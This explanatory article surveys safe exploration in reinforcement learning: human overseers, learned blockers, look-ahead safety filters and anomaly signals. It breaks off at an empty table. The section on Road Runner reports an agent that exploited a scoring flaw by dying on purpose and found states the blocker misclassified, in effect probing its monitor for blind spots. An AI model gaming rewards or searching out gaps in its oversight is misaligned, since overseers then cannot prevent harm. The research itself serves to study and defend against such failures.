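# Human intervention and anomaly prediction for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

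## Reinforcement learning and the danger of exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. Over many repetitions, it becomes more likely to choose the actions that brought more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari video games better than people do, and to make robots walk, grasp objects and climb stairs.

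A reinforcement learning agent must sometimes try an action whose result it does not know. In a video game, a bad guess loses a life and the game restarts, but on a real machine it may break the machine or injure someone nearby. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) write in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. They take this point from William Saunders and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing agents under the supervision of a human who could block their moves.

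The obvious remedy is to let a person stop the agent's action. In an *intervention*, an overseer blocks, replaces or takes over the agent's action during learning. The *overseer* is a person or a program standing in for one. A *catastrophe* is an outcome that the overseer will not accept even once. A robot causes a catastrophe if it breaks someone's wrist, but dropping a part is only poor performance.

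### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot arm picks parts from a tray and packs them into a box while a person works at the same bench. Time is divided into steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, including the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the parts and the person's hands. The *action* $a_t$ is what the arm does next, such as turning each joint slightly. The *reward* $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ might be 1 when a part lands in the box and 0 otherwise. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and learning means changing the policy. The next state depends on the current state and action through the probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which the agent usually does not know. The agent often does not see the whole state either, since a camera image can look the same whether or not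 a hand is behind the box.

The agent's goal is the largest possible sum of future rewards, the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. When each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds. Discounting also applies to penalties, so with these values an injury ten seconds after the action that caused it counts for less than a hundredth of its full weight.

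The *action value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

An agent with accurate values for the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state. It has to estimate those values from experience, and a standard way of doing so is Q-learning. After each step from $s$ to a new state $s'$, the algorithm nudges its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

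$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. *Reinforcement Learning* works this through for a corridor of three states in which only the last step, out of the third state, earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the first episode (one run from start to finish) sets the value of that last step to 1. The second gives the step before it a value of 0.9, and the third gives the step before that 0.81. News of the reward travels backwards.

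If an injury scored at −1 replaces the reward, the agent has to cause the injury once before any of its estimates changes. The value of the fatal step then drops to −1, but the steps leading up to it keep their old values as long as a harmless action is still available at the end of the corridor, because the update uses only the value of the *best* next action. The agent therefore learns to avoid the fatal step, but not to stay away from the place where that step is possible.

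### Why the agent must explore

*Exploration* means choosing an action that does not currently look best in order to learn more. The simplest method, $\epsilon$-greedy, takes the best-looking action with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and a random one with probability $\epsilon$. The agent therefore takes each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions with probability at least $\epsilon / |\mathcal{A}|$ in every state, even actions it has already found harmful. Engineers commonly shrink $\epsilon$ towards zero during training, so most of the random actions happen early, when the agent knows least.

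Boltzmann exploration is less crude because it makes actions with higher estimated rewards more probable, so actions that seem bad become rare. *Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a comparison in which two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 9. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ takes the worse action 5% of the time, while a Boltzmann agent with a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 1 almost never does. But this protects only against harm that the estimates already reflect. The agent will still try a harmful action if it has never taken that action before and the default estimate is middling.

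The danger extends beyond any single exploration method. The classical proof that Q-learning finds the best policy, for problems small enough to store every value in a table, assumes that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often, including any catastrophic ones. If someone prevents the agent from taking certain actions, the proof no longer applies, and what the agent will learn has to be analyzed separately.

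An *on-policy* method can learn only from actions that its current policy chose. *Off-policy learning* can also use actions from other sources, such as an older version of the policy, the log of another control system, or a human demonstration. Q-learning is off-policy, which makes it a natural fit for human oversight because it can learn from the actions an overseer substitutes for the agent's own. Off-policy methods usually keep past steps $(s, a, r, s')$ in a *replay buffer*, from which the algorithm draws random batches. The algorithm can then use one step on the real machine for many updates, and random sampling avoids batches of near-identical consecutive steps. However, when an algorithm combines neural networks, off-policy data and targets built from its own estimates, the estimates can grow without bound. This combination is known as the deadly triad.

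### Learning from an expert

*Imitation learning* uses no reward. An expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record to choose the expert's action in each state. However, the record contains only the states that the expert reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how this makes errors compound. After one mistake the learner may be in a state unlike any it trained on, where further mistakes are likely, so an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can add up to $T^2\epsilon$ to the total loss over $T$ steps. The paper proposes DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the learner acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. The added loss then grows as $uT\epsilon$,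 where $u$ measures how much a single wrong action adds to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The improvement is large when the expert can recover within a few steps, because $u is then small, but in the worst case $u$ is proportional to $T$ and the improvement disappears. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where recovery is possible or a fall does little harm. Plain DAgger does not prevent catastrophes, from which no expert can recover, because the learner's own action is still carried out even when the expert's label differs.

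### What "safe" can mean

Researchers use the word for three different achievements: few failures after training, few failures during training, and no catastrophe at any time. An agent can have the first without the second. It may crash ten thousand times while it learns and then drive perfectly, which is fine in a simulator and ruinous on a road. An agent with few failures during training may still have had one too many. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, ask for guarantees both on the finished policy and during learning, and they sort the guarantees by strength. At the weakest level the designer merely discourages violations, by a penalty or by a limit on their expected total cost:

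$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

where $c$ scores the violation at each step and $d$ is the budget. A stronger guarantee makes each step safe with a probability of at least $p$. The strongest allows no violation at any step.

The gap between these levels is wider than it looks. An agent that injures one person in every hundred episodes meets a budget of 0.01 injuries per episode exactly. A probability of 0.999 per step sounds strict, yet over 1,000 independent steps it leaves only about a 37% chance of no violation at all. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, make the same complaint about limits on expected cost, which permit failures in individual runs, and put a stricter condition in their place. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of failure states, they require

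$$\Pr\left[\,s_t \notin \mathcal{F}\ \text{for all } t\,\right] = 1$$

This condition comes closest to what an overseer wants if they will not accept a particular outcome even once. It is also the hardest to meet without extensive prior knowledge.

### What safety without a human must know in advance

Three common approaches do not need a human to intervene in real time. Simulation lets the agent make its mistakes on a simulated copy of the machine, but its designers must already have a good enough model of the machine, the room and the people in it. A constraint on expected cost requires no such model, but someone must define in advance a cost function that covers every kind of failure that matters, and the agent may still have to incur the cost to learn which situations produce it. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead towards failure, so the engineer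 must know which states count as failures and how actions change the state.

Filters work best where that knowledge exists. Oh and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. They prove that an agent training with this filter never leaves the set. They also prove that a policy that is optimal with the filter performs as well as the best safe policy, as long as it still runs through the filter. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks, filtered agents committed no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as agents without a filter. The theorem assumes that the perfect filter exists and that every episode begins inside the safe set. To compute that set for the packing arm, an engineer would need a bound on how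 the person at the bench might move.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) corrects the agent's actions using only a simplified model of the robot's motion and a function, written by hand, that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It applies the corrections only in simulation, and adds a reward for proposing actions that need none. A humanoid robot with the resulting policy then avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without the corrections. This result concerns the safety of the finished policy, since the dangerous part of the learning took place in simulation, where nothing could break. The method also requires someone to express the danger as a formula, which is easier for the edge of a stair than for a colleague's hand.

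Without such advance knowledge, an agent may cause harm before it learns to act safely. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case in which no safe policy is known at the start. The agent spends an initial phase estimating one, and the only guarantee during that phase is a limit on the violation in each episode. All the policies it executes later are safe, with high probability. This is a good trade-off when the constraint is a budget on wear or energy, but not when the violations are injuries.

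### Where the human comes in

A person can often recognise a dangerous movement without being able to define one. Goecks (2020) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that people can demonstrate a task, intervene to prevent a catastrophe or judge how well a policy is doing after seeing very little data, while reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of samples. However, Gu and colleagues say that complex real applications would require a prohibitive amount of human labour, and suggest that the robot should ask for help as well as receive it.

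The form of oversight determines how much attention the human gives and when. Requiring a human to approve every action is the strictest safeguard, because a catastrophe can then happen only if the human makes a mistake. If the human instead watches and may step in, actions go ahead by default. Most actions then require no effort from the human, but the human has to notice danger and react before the movement finishes. A human who is called only when there is a warning can do other work in the meantime. A program monitors the agent by scoring how far a coming state or action departs from what is normal or acceptable, but the human is not alerted to dangers the program fails to flag.

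The packing arm is a difficult case for all of these arrangements. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second beside the person at the bench, and one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that the arm would injure the person if it carried the decision out. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions. The overseer has a stop button and a hand control for steering the arm, and lets ordinary clumsiness pass because the arm learns to grip by dropping parts. A dangerous decision may look much like an ordinary reach until the arm is already moving. Dangerous decisions may also come at uneven intervals, since the rate is only an average, and that average can change as the policy changes.

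## Blocking dangerous actions: the human overseer and the learned blocker

A *model-free* agent learns values or a policy without learning to predict what an action will lead to, so it finds out that an action is bad only by trying it or a similar one. The argument for human intervention is that someone has to supply that knowledge from outside, because even one catastrophe is unacceptable. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, went further and concluded that human oversight was at that time the only way to avoid every accident in complex real-world settings.

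The premise about model-free agents is a little weaker than it sounds, because the "similar" action need not itself be catastrophic. A robot arm that has bumped into a foam block might become more careful near a hand if its neural network responds to the two in the same way. But the engineer finds out whether it does only when the arm encounters a hand. A more serious objection is that outside knowledge could come from a simulator, demonstrations, or a learned model of the world instead of a human overseer.

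Saunders and colleagues doubt that simulation will work for the tasks most critical for safety. These tasks involve people, who change their behaviour in response to a machine in ways that nobody can simulate accurately. They think imitation is useful as a starting point, because a policy copied from a human is much safer than a random one. But any deviation from the human's behaviour may be unsafe, and later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic actions that the demonstrations never contained.

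The reply from model-based learning is harder to dismiss, and Saunders and colleagues list it as a promising extension of their work. A *model-based* agent learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, so it might foresee a catastrophe without ever having caused one, much as chemists avoid certain substances that nobody has yet been exposed to. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove that this can work under certain assumptions, chiefly that the model is accurate enough and that planning a short time ahead is enough to avoid the unsafe states. Accuracy is the weak point, since an agent that has stayed well away from danger has little data about it. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an imperfect model can lead to real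 violations even when it predicted that the action would satisfy every constraint.

A model that predicts what will happen also doesn't specify which outcomes are unacceptable. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which people supply both kinds of knowledge. They explore the environment thoroughly while avoiding its unsafe parts, and their recorded movements are used to train a model of how the environment changes. Their feedback is then used to train a second model, which predicts the reward. The agent can try risky actions inside the model of the environment, so nobody has to step in to stop it.

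So the argument proves less than Saunders and colleagues concluded. Knowledge of the danger has to come from outside, in practice usually from people, but they do not have to provide it by intervening in real time. The case for intervention is convenience. Saunders said in an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best action.

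### How much an overseer needs to know

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Trial without Error*, had already worked on blocking. Their earlier paper, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), uses a much simpler setting, a grid world with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent chooses to step into lava, the human sends no action to the environment. The agent stays on its square and receives a reward of −200 or less. It gets no signal that it was blocked, so it cannot distinguish this penalty from one given by the environment. In the experiments, a program played the part of the human.

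Abel and colleagues also worked out how good the overseer's judgement has to be. Suppose the overseer's estimates $Q_H(s,a)$ of the action values never differ by more than $\beta$ from the true values $Q^*(s,a)$ under the best policy, and the overseer blocks every action for which

$$Q_H(s,a) < \max_b Q_H(s,b) - 2\beta$$

The best action always gets through, since at worst its estimate is $\beta$ too low and a rival's is $\beta$ too high. A bad action gets through only if its true value lies within $4\beta$ of the best, which is the margin of $2\beta$ plus an error of $\beta$ on each side. Recognising a catastrophe can take far less knowledge than doing the task well. In the lava world, a step into a pit is about 200 worse than the best move, so an overseer whose estimates are wrong by almost 50 would still block every such step, although it would be useless as a guide to the goal.

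In a small grid world, a stored list of blocked state–action pairs can eventually replace the human. Larger tasks have too many states for a list, so the replacement has to generalise from the cases the human has judged.

### The scheme of 2017

Saunders and colleagues called their scheme HIRL, for human intervention reinforcement learning. At each step the human sees the state $s$ and the action $a$ that the agent proposes, before the action takes effect. A harmless action goes through. If the action is catastrophic, the human substitutes a safe action $a^*$, and the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ instead of the reward that the safe action would have earned:

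$$(\text{action executed},\ \text{reward received}) = \begin{cases}(a^*,\ r^*) & \text{if the human blocks } a\\ (a,\ R(s,a)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each decision yields a pair $(s,a)$ labelled with whether the human blocked the action. The researchers used these labelled pairs to train the *blocker*, a classifier that imitates the human's decisions. They used a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. The blocker computes a number $B(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 from the game screen and the proposed action, and blocks the action if this number exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

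The choice of $\tau$ matters because a false alarm blocks a harmless action, whereas a miss lets a catastrophe happen. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, at which the blocker stops many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the task. Once the blocker performs well on held-out examples, it takes over from the human. It stays in place permanently because the agent may still try a catastrophic action at random or after forgetting that it was bad.

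In the experiments, the blocker followed a fixed rule in each game rather than learning which safe action to substitute. When it blocked an action in Pong, it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it removed the command to fire from the agent's action. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again and received a penalty for each blocked choice. The blocker always allowed the action it scored as least dangerous, so that the agent always had a move. This rule assumes that a safe action still exists.

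The scheme also needs a human who can keep up with the agent. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down, which is possible in software but would not help with a packing arm that makes ten decisions a second next to a moving person.

### Three Atari games

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the barriers that protect the agent in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

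They chose only *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which the agent can still avert by changing course just before they happen. For example, the Pong paddle can turn upwards at the last moment. A *non-local* catastrophe is already unavoidable by then. Losing a point in Pong is often non-local, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The overseer needs no skill at the game to prevent a locally avoidable catastrophe, because they only have to recognise that it is imminent and know one action that averts it.

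Saunders and Girish Sastry oversaw the agents themselves. In each game, they watched a new agent for 4.5 hours, paused the game to train the blocker, then let the agent learn at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours with only the blocker overseeing it. In Space Invaders, their penalties had a side effect. The agent starts at the left, and after a few blocked shots at the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier and never went near the others. Collecting examples of shots at the other barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

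Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still amounts to about a thousand deaths in ten million frames.

The Pong blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by agents it had not been trained with, including agents with a different learning algorithm and one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone. This is good evidence that the blocker had learned the rule rather than one agent's habits, but it was a very simple rule based on the height of the paddle. Saunders and colleagues did not expect their implementation to scale to harder games, mainly because collecting enough examples would take too many hours of human work.

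### Why a penalty alone was not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a severe penalty could replace blocking. They trained agents under the same human protection at first, then relied on the penalty alone. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than the best score an agent could reach in an episode, so that no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. A penalty that large was impossible in Space Invaders because the algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the games.

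The likely reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on other data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had described this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops producing examples of it, and the old examples drop out of the replay buffer or become a tiny share of the training data. As the network keeps changing to fit the rest of the data, its low estimate for the catastrophic action can rise again. The agent then has to repeat the catastrophe to relearn that it is bad.

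Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation with their trained Pong agent. Because the blocker was still at work, they counted attempted catastrophes. An attempt might result from forgetting, or simply from the fact that the agent picks its actions partly at random. The researchers switched off the learning and the randomness separately and together, and found these rates of attempted catastrophes per episode:

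| How the agent chose its action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

When the researchers removed the randomness but let the agent keep learning, the rate rose. It fell only when they froze the network. After an ordinary Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The test covers only one game and one learning algorithm, but the pattern is hard to explain by anything except forgetting. The blocker does not have this problem because it is not trained further after the human leaves.

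Lipton and colleagues instead trained a separate network to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, and subtracted its prediction from the agent's value targets. This network learns from equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and its store of dangerous states is never emptied, so it does not forget them. On toy problems, agents trained this way learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. However, they had to cause some catastrophes first to fill the store of dangerous states, so the method helps prevent repeated catastrophes but not the first one.

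### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

Road Runner has a well-known scoring flaw. If the agent dies at the right moment on the first level, it repeats part of that level, where it earns more points than it would on the harder second level. An agent that maximises its score can therefore learn to die on purpose. The researchers had declared every death on the first level a catastrophe, so the blocker should have made this strategy impossible.

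With an early version of the blocker, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. In the videos, the researchers saw the bird run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker stopped the familiar ways of dying but not this one, presumably because a bird at the top of the screen looked unlike the examples in its training data.

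The agent found this gap without needing any representation of the blocker. It tried actions at random, and whenever the blocker failed to prevent a death that raised the score, learning made the agent more likely to repeat it. In effect, the agent was searching for inputs that the blocker would misclassify. A blocker's miss rate on old examples is therefore a poor guide to its later performance when the reward favours what the blocker is supposed to prevent. The blocker's own mistakes partly caused the distribution shift, which is the change in the states it met after training.

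The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the blocker. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which suggests that much of the failure came from labelling errors rather than from the method. But the researchers looked for those errors only after the agent had died many times, and discovering a wrong label that way would be unacceptable with the packing arm. The short conference version of *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) reports only on Pong and Space Invaders.

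Saunders conceded in the 2020 interview that in many domains the human may not be able to hand over fully to the blocker. If the agent meets some situations only late in training, either the human has to watch the whole time or something has to detect the new situation and bring the human back.

### Looking several steps ahead

A blocker that judges one action at a time can also recognise danger too late to prevent it. If the packing arm is swinging fast towards someone's wrist, the blocker may correctly classify the next command as dangerous when no command can stop the arm any longer. Lipton and colleagues had the same problem with their warning network. When they set it to warn only a few steps before a catastrophe, the catastrophe was already inevitable by the time the warnings came, and the method did not seem to help.

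In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) combined the blocker with a learned model of the environment. The agent used the model to predict the outcomes of action sequences and chose among them by predicted reward. The blocker then judged the chosen action in isolation, as in the 2017 work. They reported that this combination needed less experience to learn than model-free methods and reached fewer catastrophic states.

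The improvement may have come simply because the agent learned faster and so proposed fewer catastrophic actions. Prediction made the agent better at its task, but the blocker did not use prediction to check for danger further ahead. A blocker that judges one action at a time would also have to be almost perfect to protect the person beside the packing arm. The arm makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and on average 3.6 of them are dangerous. A blocker that caught 98% of the dangerous ones would let one through about every 14 hours.

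Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, applied the blocker to the predicted future. Before each action, their system uses a learned model to work out where the agent's current policy would take it over the next $C$ steps, and the blocker scores every step of this predicted path. The system keeps four versions of the model and four of the blocker, and averages their results to give $\bar{B}$. The highest score on the path decides:

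$$p = \max_{1 \le c \le C}\ \bar{B}\left(\hat{s}_{c-1},\, \hat{a}_{c-1},\, \hat{s}_{c}\right)$$

where the hats mark predicted states and actions. If $p$ exceeds the threshold, a planner takes over. It searches the model for a sequence of actions that earns reward while keeping away from states labelled unsafe, carries out only the first action of that sequence, and leaves the system to repeat the check at the next step. Whether the system intervenes depends on the agent's policy as well as its position. If the agent would steer clear of the obstacle by itself, the planner does not interfere.

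In the main test, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 per step had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. In one version, the puck could change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it could stop at once, which made the collision locally avoidable. In the other, it could change its speed by only 0.002 per step.

The braking distance shows how far ahead the system has to look. A puck that moves at speed $v$ and brakes by $a$ per step travels about $v^2/2a$ before it stops. At constant speed it covers $Cv$ in $C$ steps, so the prediction reveals a head-on collision in time only if

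$$C > \frac{v}{2a}$$

This comes to 6.25 steps for the slow-braking puck, and Xu and colleagues looked 10 steps ahead. They looked one step ahead for the puck that can stop at once. They found that once the look-ahead was long enough, extending it prevented few further catastrophes and mostly added computation.

They compared their system with a version of the 2017 scheme that had the same blocker and the same planner for replacement actions but did not look ahead. This version protected the puck that could stop at once but failed in the other four tasks, which were all simulated and included a jointed arm and a four-legged walking robot. The full system avoided both local and non-local catastrophes far more effectively, with close to zero catastrophes in the two puck tasks. Its agent also received a graded penalty near danger and a bonus for exploring safe regions, so the improvement cannot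 be attributed to look-ahead alone. The braking puck task is still the clearest evidence for look-ahead, because a purely local blocker cannot succeed there.

Choosing $C$ requires knowledge of the task, and Xu and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee. The human labelled only contact with the obstacle, which took about a tenth of a second per label, and the model learned which earlier states led to it. This approach is practical only in simulation, because a human who steps in at the moment of contact is too late to save a puck that needs a dozen steps to stop. On a real machine, the overseer would have to anticipate collisions until the model could predict them well enough to take over.

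### What later systems kept

The most durable part of the 2017 scheme is the check on each action the agent proposes before it is executed, an idea that other researchers were developing at the same time. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls this kind of safety filter a *shield*. If the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, the shield can remove the unsafe ones. If the actions are continuous, such as joint speeds, it can shift the command into the safe range. The textbook also covers *recovery policies*, which take over when the agent is likely to enter an unsafe state and steer it back. Its advice on learning differs somewhat from the 2017 practice, because it recommends that the agent's value estimates reflect the action the environment received, and not only the unsafe one the agent proposed.

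*Latent safety filters* still combine a blocker with a learned model of the world. They work on the *latent*, the compressed description of camera images that the model uses to make predictions. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the researchers still judged what counted as a failure, but they did so afterwards, by labelling recorded images by hand. They trained a classifier on these labels, then used it with the model to compute a policy for avoiding failure and a value that indicates whether the robot can still avoid it. When a person operating a real robot by remote control tried to pull a bag of sweets up sharply by its closed end, the value dropped below the safe threshold and the filter overrode the command.

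Latent safety filters also still have the weakness that appeared in Road Runner. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the learned model can predict harmless outcomes in situations it has no data about, and the filter then fails to prevent even kinds of failure that it already covers. A filter can also distinguish only what the compressed description preserves. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs, which use the human's safety labels to train a classifier added to a finished model, the model itself, or a separate network beside it. If the compressed description is the same whether there is a hand or an empty space behind the box, a classifier added afterwards cannot tell the two apart.

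Later work kept the human involved. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews systems for training real robots in which the operator generally still watches, decides when to step in and makes the correction. Its own design gives these tasks to a second learning agent, with human takeover as a backstop. Unlike the frozen blocker of 2017, this agent keeps learning alongside the policy it supervises, so it can adapt to new behaviour but lacks the protection against forgetting that freezing provided.

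In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige had the agent itself ask for approval when its surroundings were unfamiliar. Before each step, the agent asks with probability $p^f$, where $f is the number of times it has already asked in the same local situation. With their setting of $p = 0.5$, it always asks the first time, half the time after one earlier question, and about 3% of the time after five. The human then chooses between two proposed actions or rejects both. They tested this in grid worlds, with a program in the human's place. The local situation there consisted of the four neighbouring squares, so the agent could count how often it had asked before. A robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice, so it needs some other measure of unfamiliarity.

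## What an anomaly is and how it can be predicted

An *anomaly* is a state or course of events that departs from what is normal or from what is acceptable, and it can do one without the other. A red mug left on the packing bench is not normal, but it does no harm. A cleaning robot that rolls off the top stair, which it passes every day, does something unacceptable in a normal place. Engineers have several ways to measure how unfamiliar a camera image is, and they use these alongside other warning signals to score anomalies. Much of the difficulty in predicting anomalies comes from measuring how far something departs from normal when the overseer cares about how far it departs from acceptable.

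### The warning signals

*Novelty* is how unlike its training data a state is. A common way to measure it uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder $e$ compresses an image $s$ into a short list of numbers, and the decoder $d$ rebuilds the image from that list. Both networks have trained only on familiar images, so they usually rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and the reconstruction error becomes the signal:

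$$u_{\text{nov}}(s) = \lVert s - d(e(s)) \rVert^2$$

This error adds up differences over all the pixels, so it is insensitive to small but important details. For example, a peg that has just missed its hole changes very few pixels. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass et al., 2023) compared several signals on robot arms and found that reconstruction error missed many failures of this kind. An alternative is to compare the compressed descriptions instead of the images, using the distance from $e(s)$ to the nearest example in the training data.

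*Disagreement* concerns the learner's choice of action. An engineer trains an ensemble of $K$ policies on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data clearly favour one action, the policies learn similar behaviour. Elsewhere they have to extrapolate, and they tend to do so differently. With $\bar\pi(s)$ for their average action, the signal is

$$u_{\text{dis}}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \pi_k(s) - \bar\pi(s) \rVert^2$$

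*HG-DAgger* (2018), a variant of DAgger in which the human decides when to take over, uses the uncertainty of the learner's model as a measure of risk. But uncertainty about the action does not measure the probability of failure. Suppose the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, and half of the policies in an ensemble steer 10 cm to the left while the other half steer 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², even though every policy has chosen a good action. Liu and colleagues found that ensembles raised many false alarms when the arm was grasping or releasing an object, because the demonstrations vary at those moments. An ensemble can also agree on a fatal action if all its members learned from the same flawed records.

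The *predicted distance to the expert* compares the learner with the person it is supposed to imitate. SafeDAgger, another variant of DAgger, defines this distance as

$$\delta(s) = \lVert \pi(s) - \pi^*(s) \rVert^2$$

where $\pi^*(s)$ is the expert's action. Nobody knows that action while the learner is in control, so SafeDAgger trains a classifier on states for which the expert has supplied one. The classifier predicts whether $\delta(s)$ exceeds a tolerance, and if it does, the expert takes over. The weakness is that equal distances can have very unequal consequences. A steering error of two degrees is harmless in an empty car park and can be fatal beside a cliff. In reinforcement learning there is a further complication, because an agent that has found a better action than the expert's is also far from the expert.

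*Risk* is the estimated probability that the agent will fail if it continues from the present state with its present policy:

$$\rho(s,a) = 1 - \Pr\left[\,\text{success} \mid s, a\,\right]$$

A *safety critic* estimates failure directly. It is an action value like the one an agent learns for reward, except that the reward gives way to a cost $c_t$, which is 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise:

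$$Q_{\text{fail}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k c_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

If the episode ends at the first failure and $\gamma = 1$, this value is the probability of failure. With a smaller $\gamma$ it is not, and discounting distorts an estimate of success in the same way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a discounted success value of 0.37, which looks like a risk of 0.63. At the last step, the same arm shows almost no risk. Liu and colleagues found that a learned success value tended to rise in a similar way as the robot got further with its task. With a fixed threshold, it produced false alarms near the beginning and misses near the end.

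*Lack of progress* requires an estimate $g(s)$, between 0 and 1, of how much of the task the agent has completed. The alarm goes off if the estimate has hardly risen over the last $m$ steps:

$$g(s_t) - g(s_{t-m}) < \epsilon$$

The estimate might come from a reward model, including one built on a network trained on both images and text. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) mentions that engineers could repurpose such models to detect failures by setting a threshold on the predicted reward.

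A score for the present state may come too late to be of use. An *anomaly predictor* scores what is about to happen, for example by applying one of these signals to the state that a learned model $\hat f$ predicts:

$$A(s,a) = u\bigl(\hat f(s,a)\bigr)$$

Repeating the prediction over several steps gives more *lead time*, the time between the warning and the last moment when someone can still avert the harm. Looking ten steps ahead gives the packing arm's overseer at most one second to notice the warning, understand it and act. The predicted states become less reliable further ahead, however, because each step builds on the errors of the one before.

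### A mug, a stair and a jammed arm

The signals give different results when something unfamiliar is harmless or something familiar is dangerous. The table applies them to the new mug on the packing bench, the cleaning robot at the top stair, and an arm that is safe but stuck, pressing a part against the rim of the box without getting it in.

| Signal | New mug, harmless | Familiar stair, deadly | Arm stuck at the rim |
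|---|---|---|---|
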